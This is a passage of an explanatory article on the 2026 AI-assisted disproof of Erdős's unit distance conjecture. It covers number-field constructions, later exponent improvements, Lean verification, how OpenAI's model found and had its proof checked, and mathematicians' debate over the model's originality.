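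Sawin also has fewer classes to sort his ideals into, because the ideals all have the same product with their mirror images, which restricts the classes their quotients can lie in. The number of classes is essentially the relative class number, h(K)/h(L), where L is the totally real field inside K. Stéphane Louboutin published a good upper bound for this number in 2000. Sawin's fields have root discriminant 1.6 × 10⁸, so Louboutin's bound is about 52,000^f, where f is the degree of L. The cruder bound in the simplified proof would give (2.6 × 10¹⁶)^f. Sawin's primes supply only about (2.5 × 10⁸)^f ideals, so his example would prove nothing with the cruder bound.

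Sawin also changes the tower to reduce the root discriminant. He lets 13 primes ramify, from 3 to 43. In the tower of Alon and colleagues, these would give a bound of 1.3 × 10¹⁶ on the root discriminant. Sawin starts from the quadratic field generated by the square root of the product of all 13 primes, and allows only enlargements that leave the root discriminant unchanged, like the step from Q(√65) to Q(√5, √13). The root discriminant is then only twice the square root of the product.

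The remaining change is to the primes that supply the steps. Alon and colleagues required the Frobenius element of such a prime to be the identity, so the prime had to split completely in the field of square roots at the bottom of the tower. The smallest primes that do so typically grow exponentially with the number of ramified primes. Sawin requires only that applying the Frobenius element twice gives the identity. In the Gaussian integers, 3 meets only this weaker condition, since i³ = −i but i⁹ = i. Every prime meets it in a field generated by square roots, because applying any symmetry of such a field twice gives the identity. Sawin can therefore use 2, 3, 5 and other small primes that the original condition excluded. A prime that meets only the weaker condition has half as many factors, each of size p² instead of p. It therefore contributes only the square root of the number of ideals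 for the same number of points, but its small size more than compensates.

The factors must still come in mirror pairs. Even a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can have such factors, although it is not the sum of two squares of whole numbers. For example, 3 stays prime in Q(√5), but there it equals φ² + (1/φ)², where φ is the golden ratio, so in Q(√5, i) it factors as (φ + i/φ)(φ − i/φ).

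Sawin's example uses 22 primes, from 2 to 179. Its Galois group has at least 12 generators, and if it has exactly 12, it has at most 36 relations. This is the most the Golod–Shafarevich theorem allows for 12 generators, since 12²/4 = 36. The exponents k are 50 for the prime 2, 31 for the prime 3 and 6 for the largest primes, compared with 7.6 × 10¹⁷ in the simplified proof.

### The search for better parameters

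Sawin wrote that he had not optimized his parameters very carefully, and others improved on them within a day. A post of 21 May, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), gave an exponent of 1.03172, found with GPT-5.5 Pro. The search then moved largely to a MathOverflow thread called "What is the unit distance exponent?". A table on Tao's GitHub site, *Erdős unit distance exponent*, records its progress during May. The main steps were these:

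| Date (2026) | Exponent | Found by | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 1.01411 | Sawin | 13 ramified primes, 22 primes supplying steps |
| 21 May | 1.03184 | mlewko, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 74 ramified primes, 1,082 supplying steps |
| 22 May | 1.03334 | spiderduckpig | a weighted count of the relations |
| 22 May | 1.03447 | Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | sharper estimates for class numbers and for the window |
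| 25 May | 1.03583 | Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | a count of points by volume, 39 ramified primes |

The large jump on 21 May came from ramifying more primes. By Sawin's criterion, 13 ramified primes allow 22 others, while 74 allow up to 1,257. Each additional ramified prime raises the discriminant, but the allowance grows with the square of their number. The other parameters matter much less. In *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, Emmerich (2026) kept Sawin's 13 ramified primes and searched for better values of the other parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines lists of whole numbers. After about 23,000 trials, the surplus rose only from 0.0141 to 0.0153. With 67 ramified primes, the same framework gave 0.031.

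Naslund's later gains required changes to the proof. Sawin still uses a packing bound for the number of points, n, which does not account for the discriminant. Counting by volume accounts for it and gives a smaller n for the same number of steps, which means a larger exponent.

The highest reported exponent is above 1.036 and comes from June updates in the MathOverflow thread, according to Emmerich. Tao's 3 July post on What's new still gave 1.03583 as the known lower bound.

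These exponents also hold for different values of n. Sawin's theorem holds for arbitrarily large n but may skip long ranges. For large N, he shows only that some suitable n lies between about N^0.02 and N. A certificate Tseng posted on 25 May has a slightly lower exponent, 1.03158935, but applies to every sufficiently large n.

### A ceiling below 4/3

Sawin also calculated the limit of his estimates for the best imaginable fields. He assumed that the relative class number is 1, so that sorting ideals into classes loses nothing, and that every small prime has as many factors as the degree allows. Large primes still don't help, because they add too many points for the extra steps they provide. The best choice is k = 5 for the prime 2, 3 for the prime 3, 2 for the prime 5 and 1 for each of 7, 11, 13 and 17, with no larger primes used. The exponent then cannot exceed 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243.

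The true ceiling is probably lower, because no known tower comes close to having such fields. Proving this would require showing that fields with many small split primes must have large relative class numbers. Lower bounds for class numbers are harder to prove than upper bounds, partly because nobody has ruled out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis that could make a class number unusually small.

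The figure of 1.243 also depends on Sawin's way of counting points and sorting ideals. Naslund has since improved both, so the calculation does not strictly apply to his version. Still, it suggests that better parameters alone will not raise the lower bound to 4/3.

### The upper bound has not moved

The exponent in the upper bound is still the 4/3 that Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984, and mathematicians have since improved only the constant in front. Pach, Raz and Solymosi (2026) proved that sets with nearly n^(4/3) unit distances must have a particular structure. They used this to show that a conjecture about rigid frameworks, which are systems of bars and joints that cannot flex, would imply the first improvement on 4/3. Raz and Solymosi have proved a weaker version of the conjecture.

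The renewed interest also led Steven Senger to publish notes from 2015 to 2021 on an abandoned attempt. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), he assumes that some set reaches n^(4/3) and runs Székely's argument backwards. In such a set, a fixed share of the points must each have at least about n^(1/3) neighbours at distance 1, and almost every arc in Székely's drawing must have about n^(2/3) crossings. Senger then takes the two closest neighbouring points on any of the circles. The circles of radius 1 around them enclose thin crescents that must contain about n^(2/3) points. He hoped to show that this crowding forces another pair to be even closer, a contradiction, but could not complete this step.

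### Distinct distances and three dimensions

Erdős's distinct distances problem seems a natural next target because his square grid is also the best known construction there, with about n/√(log n) different distances. Guth and Katz's lower bound implies that a better construction could reduce this number by a factor of at most √(log n), up to a constant. In his remarks in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explains why number fields probably cannot achieve even this reduction.

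The points would again be the algebraic integers of K in a window, and their squared distances would be positive elements of L. The candidates for these squared distances outnumber the points by a factor that grows exponentially with the degree, so the construction would have to rule out most of them. In the ordinary grid, 3 and 7 are never squared distances, because primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 must divide a sum of two squares an even number of times. Primes of L that stay prime in K impose the same restriction, but a prime of size q reduces the number of possible distances only by a factor of 1 + 1/q. For unit distances, by contrast, each prime of L that splits in K at least doubles the number of ideals, whatever its size.

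This approach fails because the loss far exceeds the gain. Even if all 78,498 primes below a million helped as much as possible, they would reduce the number of distances by a factor of only about 15 per unit of degree. Imposing that many conditions on a Golod–Shafarevich tower would take at least 560 generators and about as many ramified primes. The resulting discriminant would increase the ratio of candidates to points by a factor with more than 400 digits per unit of degree.

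In three dimensions, the distance 1 can occur at least about n^(4/3) times among n points. The whole-number points in a ball of radius n^(1/3) form about n² pairs but have only about n^(2/3) different squared distances, so some distance must occur that often, and it can be scaled to 1. A more careful count gives n^(4/3) log log n. To improve this by a power of n, a number field would need a squared length with far more representations than average. But the number of ways to write m as a sum of three squares is never much more than √m, and it depends on the small primes only through a product of factors close to 1. Each prime of size q contributes a factor of either 1/(1 − 1/q) or 1/(1 + 1/q). These small factors would have to outweigh a discriminant that grows exponentially with the degree. Sawin considers this harder than the distinct distances problem, because some of the primes now hinder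 the construction.

### Proofs checked by computer

Two groups have translated OpenAI's proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) produced a 14,831-line version with Theo, a system of cooperating AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude, and describe it in *Beyond the Library*. Aleph Prover, a system from the company Logical Intelligence, produced an independent version of roughly 33,000 lines. The reference list of *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) dates that version to 28 May, eight days after the announcement.

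Both versions assume two older results, the Golod–Shafarevich theorem and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations. Lean checks that the disproof follows from these two statements, but not that the statements are true. The assumption adds little doubt, since number theorists have used both results since the 1960s. A mistake in translating them into Lean would be a greater concern, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues checked both statements by hand against the original sources.

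A complete Lean proof would also have to include proofs of these two theorems. Morrison's entry, which poses the full result as a challenge, still listed it as unsolved in mid-June 2026. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, who compare their work with Aleph Prover's, also assumed both theorems without proving them.

However, a complete Lean proof shows that the stronger version of Erdős's conjecture, with the bound n^(1 + C/log log n), is false. Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof that avoids class field towers, and the AI systems Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex together formalized it in one working day on 11 June. The formal proof, in the repository *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, uses only Lean's standard axioms. The result does not rule out the weaker version, with the bound n^(1+o(1)).

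Alpöge's proof uses fields generated by i and the square roots of more and more primes. The root discriminants of these fields grow, but slowly enough for the proof to work if the number of split primes grows too. With g square roots and t primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, there are at least 2^(t·2^(g−1)) ideals to sort into classes. The logarithm of the class number is at most about 2^g · g log g, so the ideals outnumber the classes once t is well above g log g. Tao describes a construction, found using Anthropic's model Mythos, that uses fields of the same kind. With optimized parameters, it gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances. This exponent also tends to 1, but far more slowly than the exponent of Erdős's grid. Tao remarks that mathematicians could easily have found this construction first and reached OpenAI's later by adding the towers.

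*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a further paper hosted on Anthropic's website, disproves the stronger version in another way. Its unit steps are pairs (u, v) of algebraic integers with u² + v² = 1, so they need no denominators. Kronecker's theorem does not prevent this, because the fields are not CM fields and the steps can be long in other coordinates. The surplus in the exponent is a constant times log log log n / log log n, which is larger than the grid's but smaller than the Mythos construction's.

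### Other problems that yielded to the same idea

In 1997 Erdős and Kenneth Falconer considered sets of n points in which every point has at least k others at the same distance from it, where the distance may vary from point to point. They predicted that k could be at most n^(o(1)). Morrison notes that the disproof immediately refutes this as well, because its points have on average a fixed power of n neighbours at distance 1.

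Within days, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov, May 2026) also used the idea to disprove a famous conjecture about arithmetic. Erdős and Szemerédi had conjectured that a finite set of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 have only 199 different pairwise sums but 2,906 different products, while the first 100 powers of 2 have 199 products but 5,050 sums. More precisely, they conjectured that a set of N real numbers always has at least N^(2−o(1)) different sums or at least that many different products.

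Their sets consist of products xg in a totally real field, where x ranges over a box of algebraic integers and g over a box of units. Units, such as 2 + √5, are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. Multiplying two units from the box gives a unit from a box only about twice as wide in each direction, so the set has far fewer products than a typical set of its size. It also has few sums, because they all lie in a single larger box of algebraic integers, provided that x ranges widely enough compared with the units. In a fixed field, the number of units up to a given size grows only like a power of the logarithm of that size, which is too slow to affect the exponent. If the degree of the field grows while the boxes keep their size, the number of units and the size of the whole set both grow exponentially with the degree.

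The degree of the field must grow here, as it must for unit distances. Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in October, in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, that sets of this kind satisfy the conjecture in every fixed field, whatever the sizes of the two boxes.

In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), Cosmin Pohoata named the two ways of enlarging such a construction. Horizontal amplification means using more primes, as Erdős did, and vertical amplification means raising the degree, as OpenAI's model did. The Elekes-Rónyai problem is to determine how few values a polynomial in two variables can take when each variable ranges over a set of n numbers.

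Fields of high degree have also settled the exponent in the minimal distance problem. In this problem, n points lie in a unit square, each with a line through it, and the aim is to keep every point as far as possible from the other points' lines. Mathematicians already knew that some point must come within about n^(−2/3) of another point's line. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) gives a matching construction from July. An earlier version achieved only n^(−4/5), using a number-field form of Imre Ruzsa's old construction of a set in which no two numbers differ by a square. The acknowledgments credit GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new idea of replacing that set with a lattice of algebraic integers of trace zero, meaning that each integer's values under the different embeddings of the field add up to zero.

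## How the model found the proof and how it was checked

According to its announcement, OpenAI ran the new model on a collection of Erdős problems to test whether advanced models could contribute to research, and the model produced a proof for the unit distance problem. Sawin credits Lijie Chen with using the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the result. Chen and two colleagues on OpenAI's reasoning research team, Alexander Wei and Hongxun Wu, describe the discovery in the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*.

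### The prompt and the answer

The model worked from a single AI-written prompt, which OpenAI printed in full in the proof paper. The prompt required a complete proof that there is, or is not, a constant C such that u(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for all large n. It did not hint at which answer is right or mention number fields. It also ruled out partial results, including any improvement on the exponent 4/3. OpenAI's staff added a note that this rule was not a judgment of the mathematical value of such an improvement, which would be a major advance.

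This is the stronger version of Erdős's conjecture, so Alpöge's one-page argument from June would have counted as a full answer. The model instead found a fixed surplus, which also refutes the weaker version.

The companion paper by Alon and colleagues describes the mathematics as generated "in one shot", meaning that the model went from the prompt to the proof without further input. The model may still have needed several attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many there were.

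According to Scientific American, the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation. Its final answer fills about three pages. The printed copy has a few typographical errors, such as "2, rd(F)" instead of 2 times rd(F), apparently because some typesetting commands were lost. The argument is complete except for theorems it cites as standard.

### What the model tried first

OpenAI has released only a shortened and rewritten version of the model's reasoning, and the outside mathematicians also saw only an edited version. It did release the model's original final answer, although Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reported that the company had withheld the model's original output. The rewritten reasoning shows which ideas the model considered, but it does not reliably show how long the model spent on each.

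In the version that OpenAI released, the model starts by looking for a loophole in the wording. Erdős's grid beats the bound for small values of C but not for large ones. Several copies of the grid, or a grid with extra isolated points, can't do better, because both changes increase n without giving any point more neighbours.

The model then considers sums of unit steps in general directions, the arrangement that gives about n log n pairs under any norm. To do better, it needs many unit steps that are all whole-number combinations of a few. Several candidates fail:

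- The 30th roots of unity are 30 unit steps, all of them whole-number combinations of just eight. But the saving grows extremely slowly for higher roots, so the number of steps stays close to log n.
- Every power of (3 + 4i)/5 lies on the unit circle. However, the Gaussian integers divided by 5^m contain only 4(2m + 1) points of the circle. For m = 10 the denominator is almost ten million, and there are 84 steps.
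- Numbers whose real and imaginary parts both have the form a + b√2, with a and b whole, come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. Yet the only ones on the unit circle are 1, −1, i and −i.

The model also looks for a proof of the conjecture. It tries Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances, which limits how many ways there are to choose two pairs of points with the same distance. If e pairs are at distance 1, there are about e² ways to choose two of them, so e can be at most about n^(3/2). This is worse than the 1984 bound of about n^(4/3). Fourier analysis, graph colouring and the theory of rigid frameworks don't get the exponent below 4/3 either.

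Number fields come up in one of these attempts at a proof. The model moves the points of any finite arrangement to positions with algebraic coordinates (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) without losing a unit distance. The polynomials may have enormous degree, which makes this step useless for proving an upper bound. The model then considers whether the high degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

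### An early version of the right idea

Soon afterwards the model comes close to the eventual construction. It supposes that a prime p splits completely in a CM field of degree 2g and so supplies 2^g unit steps. If the construction needed only p^g points, then taking p = 2 would give every point about as many neighbours as there are points. That would violate the 1984 upper bound, so the estimate must have left something out. The model repeatedly uses this bound to catch estimates that are too optimistic.

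The model looks for a drawback that it has not yet accounted for. It considers whether 2 might be unable to split into so many factors, but recalls that class field theory provides fields in which it does. It then suspects that the problem lies in the ideals, which may not consist of the multiples of a single number. Where they do, that number may be very large in some coordinates. The model also names the fields that the final proof uses, a tower with bounded root discriminant in which a fixed prime splits completely. But it guesses that they might give no more unit distances than Erdős's grid, and it moves on because it has no theorem to control the sizes.

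The finished proof needs no such theorem, because the sizes cancel in the quotients α/ᾱ.

The model next tries to avoid denominators by using units that lie on the unit circle. A CM field has only finitely many of these, so the model turns to fields of degree d with one mirror-image pair of complex positions and all other positions real. Such a field can have about d/2 independent units that lie on the circle in the complex positions and can be large or small in the real ones. If these units were small enough, a set of about d^d points could have about (log d)^(d/2) neighbours per point. For any constant C, this would exceed the e^(Cd) neighbours per point that Erdős's bound allows once d is large enough.

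The model treats this as a probable mistake and rechecks the calculation. It confirms that different field elements remain different points in the plane, that adding one of these units moves a point by distance 1, and that the total stays below the 1984 bound. The remaining gap concerns the regulator, a number that measures how large a field's independent units have to be. The model needs fields whose regulators grow at most exponentially with the degree, but cannot show that any exist. It calls the idea "a serious stress test rather than a solution".

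The idea was better than the model's assessment of it. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, the later paper on Anthropic's website, uses closely related steps to disprove the stronger version of the conjecture, and its surplus has the same form as the one in the model's estimate.

Arul Shankar, a number theorist and one of the companion paper's nine authors, describes the rest in his remarks there. The model went quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that...", and then worked methodically towards the proof. This later stage includes the complete argument with 2-towers and the switch to 3-towers. Shankar also notes that the model spent a large majority of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The prompt may have contributed to this persistence.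 Several times the model concluded that it could neither prove nor refute the bound, and since partial progress did not count, it had no acceptable answer to give.

### Checks inside OpenAI

OpenAI first ran the model's output through what it calls an AI grading pipeline, which rated the solution as correct with high confidence. The company's researchers and mathematicians then examined it closely. OpenAI has not published the pipeline's error rate, so the rating is weak evidence that the proof is correct. But the pipeline reduced the work for people, who could start with answers that had already passed one check.

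After this first check, people at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent, to reorganize the proof for readers, explain the steps in more detail and add references. They sent a draft to mathematicians outside the company. Sawhney told Scientific American that the experience felt "like magic", because the model's output resembled his own way of working.

### The outside check and the episode of October 2025

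OpenAI had good reason to be careful. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian magazine, the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution.

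OpenAI did not mention this episode when it announced the disproof in May, but the outside review addressed the weakness of the 2025 solutions, which could be correct without being new. This time the reviewers included Bloom, who keeps the record of what is known about each Erdős problem, and several number theorists who knew the papers a solution might have come from. They found earlier work on many of the ingredients but no earlier disproof.

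The review moved quickly. According to Scientific American, the model ran in early May. The companion paper's bibliography lists Bloom's page on the problem as accessed on 9 May, so work on the paper had probably begun by then, eleven days before the announcement.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gives the fullest account of the checking in his remarks in the paper by Alon and colleagues. Sellke and Sawhney asked him to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, in particular Golod and Shafarevich's infinite towers. He had seen the unit distance problem on Bloom's website but knew little of its history. He soon convinced himself that the solution was correct, and he found it clever and natural. He then spent much of the following weekend on possible improvements and variants.

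Gowers first heard of the result in a video call with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics. He misunderstood, and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture until he read an email sent to all nine mathematicians the next morning. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, so his praise is not a separate check of the proof. The evidence that the proof is correct comes mainly from the number theorists in the group.

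Victor Wang says the checking went smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages and needs only the algebraic number theory of a first or second graduate course. He thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the argument had been somewhat longer. The difficult theorems the proof relies on, such as the one by Golod and Shafarevich, were decades old, so the reviewers mainly had to check that the model had applied and combined them correctly.

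Besides reading the proof, the group wrote their own version. It uses a different tower and needs only one split prime, so it would still hold if the model had made a mistake with its tower or its split primes. They thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for their bound on the class number.

OpenAI chose the reviewers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the company gave them early access and then published their reactions. The case for the proof does not rest on their word, though. According to Scientific American, they wrote their paper without OpenAI's direct involvement, and anyone has been able to check both versions of the argument since 20 May. Two groups have also translated the proof into Lean.

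### Repeated runs and a second laboratory

After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on an answer, and published a chart of the success rates in its announcement. Repeated runs can show whether the first proof was a fluke, but not how often the model would solve a randomly chosen open problem, because OpenAI chose this one for the reruns after the model had already solved it.

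That would require the results on the rest of the collection. OpenAI's announcement and proof paper do not give the number of problems, the number of wrong proofs the model produced or the cost of the successful run. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or computing resources. OpenAI did publish the prompt it used, which an AI had written, but it has not disclosed the training data.

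Staff at Anthropic soon reported that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to many copies of the model, which could not see each other's work. One copy then summarized the approaches and passed the summary to further copies, which also worked independently. The engineer Sholto Douglas called the result a "cute, simple proof". Mythos often used a different approach from OpenAI's model.

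This supports the view that the first success was not a fluke of one system, but it is not an exact repetition. OpenAI states that its model had no scaffolding (a surrounding program that organizes a search through proof strategies), whereas the Anthropic team used it. Anthropic's staff also knew by then that the conjecture was false, which made the problem much more promising to devote computing time to, even if they told the model nothing. The Mythos construction that Tao describes would have satisfied OpenAI's prompt but does not refute the weaker version of the conjecture.

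Within a day of the announcement, other mathematicians used the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to raise Sawin's exponent. They started from a published proof, so their success does not show that a public model could have found the disproof.

### In what sense the model worked alone

OpenAI calls the solution "completely automated", which is accurate for the step from the question to the proof. Nobody suggested looking for a counterexample, pointed the model to number fields, or corrected a draft. AI systems also worded the question and were the first to judge the answer.

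People built the model and the grading pipeline, and decided to test the model on Erdős problems. Erdős posed this one, and Bloom's website had made it easy to find, along with its history and the known bounds. After the model produced the proof, people established that it was correct and new, added references the model had left out, and found the simpler version that most readers will learn. Sawin obtained the surplus of 0.014. Bloom considers the original proof completely valid, but writes that the researchers at OpenAI and the outside mathematicians improved it significantly.

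## The view that the model showed mathematical originality

Arul Shankar makes the boldest claim for the model in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues. He writes that current AI models are more than helpers to human mathematicians and are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". OpenAI quoted this in its announcement and went further, predicting that AI would soon play a serious role in "the creative parts of research". Shankar had not come across the unit distance problem before he read the proof, so he was judging the proof as number theory.

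### What Shankar found ingenious

Shankar describes two changes from Erdős's construction. First, Erdős fixed the number field and varied the primes, while the model fixed the primes and varied the field. Some number theorists make this switch routinely. For example, half of all primes split in the Gaussian integers. If one instead fixes the prime 5 and varies the quadratic field, 5 splits in 5/12 of the fields.

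Second, the model let the degree of the fields grow without limit by taking them from a class field tower. Shankar considers this much less common, especially in problems where the dimension is fixed. Most earlier applications of such towers to lattices concerned codes and sphere packings, which are already high-dimensional problems. The unit distance problem is about points in the plane, so using a lattice with thousands of dimensions is not an obvious approach.

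Raising the degree of the number field can give more ways to write a whole number as a sum of two squares. For example, in whole numbers, 29 is a sum of two squares only as 2² + 5², apart from order and signs. With numbers from Q(√5), it is also 3² + (2√5)². Alon and colleagues point out that, along a suitable tower of fields, the number of such sums for one fixed whole number grows exponentially with the degree. They describe the growing degree as a novel ingredient of the model's argument.

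Shankar also thinks the model's long search for a counterexample points to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. Of these, only good intuition would be a sign of originality, and the rewritten reasoning that OpenAI released cannot show how much each contributed.

### Tsimerman's failed attempt

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had looked for a counterexample. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he considered families of varying number fields whose degree stays below a fixed limit. He worked on this only briefly and made no progress.

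Fields of bounded degree are not enough, because larger point sets then require more and larger primes, as in Erdős's grid. Choosing fields in which more of the small primes split only makes the primes about half as large, and the surplus depends on the logarithm of their size.

Tsimerman had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The approach takes a lot of time and makes it hard to keep any intuition about which quantities will dominate. A mathematician has to decide how large the primes and the window should be, whether to take large products, and how much splitting to require, since fields with more splitting are harder to construct. The model, Alon and colleagues, and Sawin each made these choices differently, and the model at first dropped the idea of using a tower.

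Sawin explains why experiments with ever larger fields would not have led anyone to the proof. In every number field, about X / log X prime ideals have size below X for large X. The best choice of primes therefore gives Erdős's bound in every fixed field. The field affects only smaller terms, which help for some values of X and hurt for others. If the bound had improved from degree 2 to degree 4 and again to degree 6, it would have been natural to let the degree tend to infinity.

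The advantage appears only when the primes stay small while the field grows. In the tower that Alon and colleagues use, a field L of degree 1,024 has 1,024 prime ideals of size 101. The general formula, X / log X, gives only about 22 for X = 101, but it does not yet apply to such small primes in such a large field.

Tsimerman concedes that nothing in the final solution is all that surprising, but he warns against reading a completed proof and declaring it "obvious after the fact". His own experience supports the warning. Unlike most people who had worked on the problem, he knew the relevant number theory and was looking for a counterexample, and he still didn't find one, though he hadn't tried for long.

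Tsimerman's remarks are better evidence that the proof was hard to find than that it was original. He sees an advantage in AI systems' ability to "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed, though he adds that this is not yet robustly true. That advantage is as much stamina as imagination. He also now has a tie to OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in July 2026, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia for a job there. He had written his remarks in May.

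### Alon, Gowers and Litt on the result

Noga Alon argues from the outcome. He writes that the AI did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do", whether or not one accepts the reasons some of his co-authors give for why AI tools might be better than people at finding such a construction. He had heard Erdős mention the problem many times in lectures, and he calls the construction elegant and clever and the answer surprising.

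This is true, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Bloom is right that most of those researchers were trying to prove the conjecture, their failure shows little about how hard it was to disprove. Tsimerman's single attempt is better evidence on that point than decades of failed proofs. Alon has since acted on his high opinion of AI, telling Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on Erdős problems, after solving a few dozen of them, because "there is no point anymore".

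Timothy Gowers says that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He adds that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman would accept the paper for any journal.

However, a journal judges a theorem and its proof, not how the author found them. A correct solution to one of the best-known problems in combinatorics would deserve publication even if it came from a long, unimaginative search. Gowers's verdict therefore shows that the result is important, but he does not use it to argue that the model is original. He suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the proof.

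Daniel Litt calls the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he finds "exciting in itself", rather than mainly as a sign of what AI might do later. He compares the proof to two famous short solutions by humans. In 2008 Zeev Dvir proved the finite field Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line in every direction, using little more than basic facts about polynomials. In 2019 Hao Huang settled the sensitivity conjecture, a roughly thirty-year-old question about functions of zeros and ones, in a few pages of linear algebra.

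The comparison helps Shankar's case, because mathematicians don't call Dvir or Huang unoriginal for using familiar tools. But Litt also treats such problems as low-hanging fruit. He told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" to find a case where experts had tried and missed something. He meant that the model was lucky in the choice of problem, not that it guessed the proof, and he expects such cases to be fairly common.

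### Mathematicians outside the companion paper

OpenAI chose the nine mathematicians, but others reached similar views without its invitation. A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America, who once wrote a paper with Erdős, accepts that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored. The model assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The columnist remarks that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. This is a fair point about double standards, although a student could also become famous for persistence.

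The computer scientist Bill Gasarch goes further in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), calling the distinction between combining known ideas and having new ones "very thin". He writes that the necessary ideas already existed, but the right combination was hard to find, and algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in combinatorial geometry. He asks whether AI is good at coming up with new concepts, and then whether humans are. If he is right about that distinction, listing the older results the model used is not enough to show that it lacked originality, since the same test would disqualify much admired human work.

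Quanta Magazine calls the proof innovative because it uses a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. That slightly overstates the novelty, because Erdős's grid already relied on factorization in the Gaussian integers. The magazine also calls the result influential, and there is strong evidence for this. In the companion paper, Bloom asks whether mathematicians learned something new about the problem from the proof, and answers with "a moderated yes". He thinks it shows that number theory is far more useful in discrete geometry than anyone suspected, though it provides no powerful new geometric tools. Within days, he and three colleagues used the same idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

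### What "original" has to mean

In *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians*, Lee (2026), a mathematician at Monash University, writes that most major breakthroughs combine expertise, sustained effort and occasional conceptual leaps that reorganize how people understand a problem. She thinks AI models excel at the first two but finds it unclear whether they can make conceptual leaps. She attributes this success mainly to the model's capacity to follow huge numbers of speculative lines of reasoning. Shankar sees a change of paradigm in the same proof. They disagree about whether fixing the primes and raising the degree was a conceptual leap or just one of many things the model tried.

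The view can be true only if mathematical originality doesn't require inventing new tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had good reason to praise the company's model, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and that it had "executed like an amazing mathematician".

Tsimerman also thought of letting the degree grow, so that idea alone can't support the view either. The original part must be the specific plan that made the idea work: keeping the primes and the window fixed, taking fields from a tower with bounded root discriminant, and letting the split primes outweigh the class number. Shankar's claim holds only if nobody had proposed this plan for unit distances before, the model didn't take it from its prompt or training data, and a specialist couldn't have reached it by routine work.

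The prompt did not mention number fields, and the reviewers knew of no earlier disproof. Tsimerman's attempt and Sawin's explanation both suggest that the plan was not routine, though this is harder to settle.

### Evidence that would count against the view

Finding an earlier text that proposed towers of fields for the unit distance problem, even without a proof, would weaken this view the most. The text could be lecture notes or an online discussion, since models learn from these as well as from published papers. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can only search for such a text themselves. The model's full reasoning could also weaken the view if it showed that the model had recalled the plan from a known source, or had found it by chance after trying thousands of combinations with no apparent reason to prefer any of them.

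The view would also be weaker if specialists could easily have found the construction once they decided to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes they would have found one. Nobody can now test this properly, because every suitable specialist knows the answer.

Repeated runs of the model provide more ambiguous evidence. Luck would be a good explanation if the model found a proof only once in many thousands of attempts. Success on almost every attempt would rule out luck, but it would also make the step look easier than eighty years without a disproof had suggested. Similarly, the later success of Anthropic's Mythos makes a fluke less likely, but it also suggests that any sufficiently capable model that tried the problem could have solved it.

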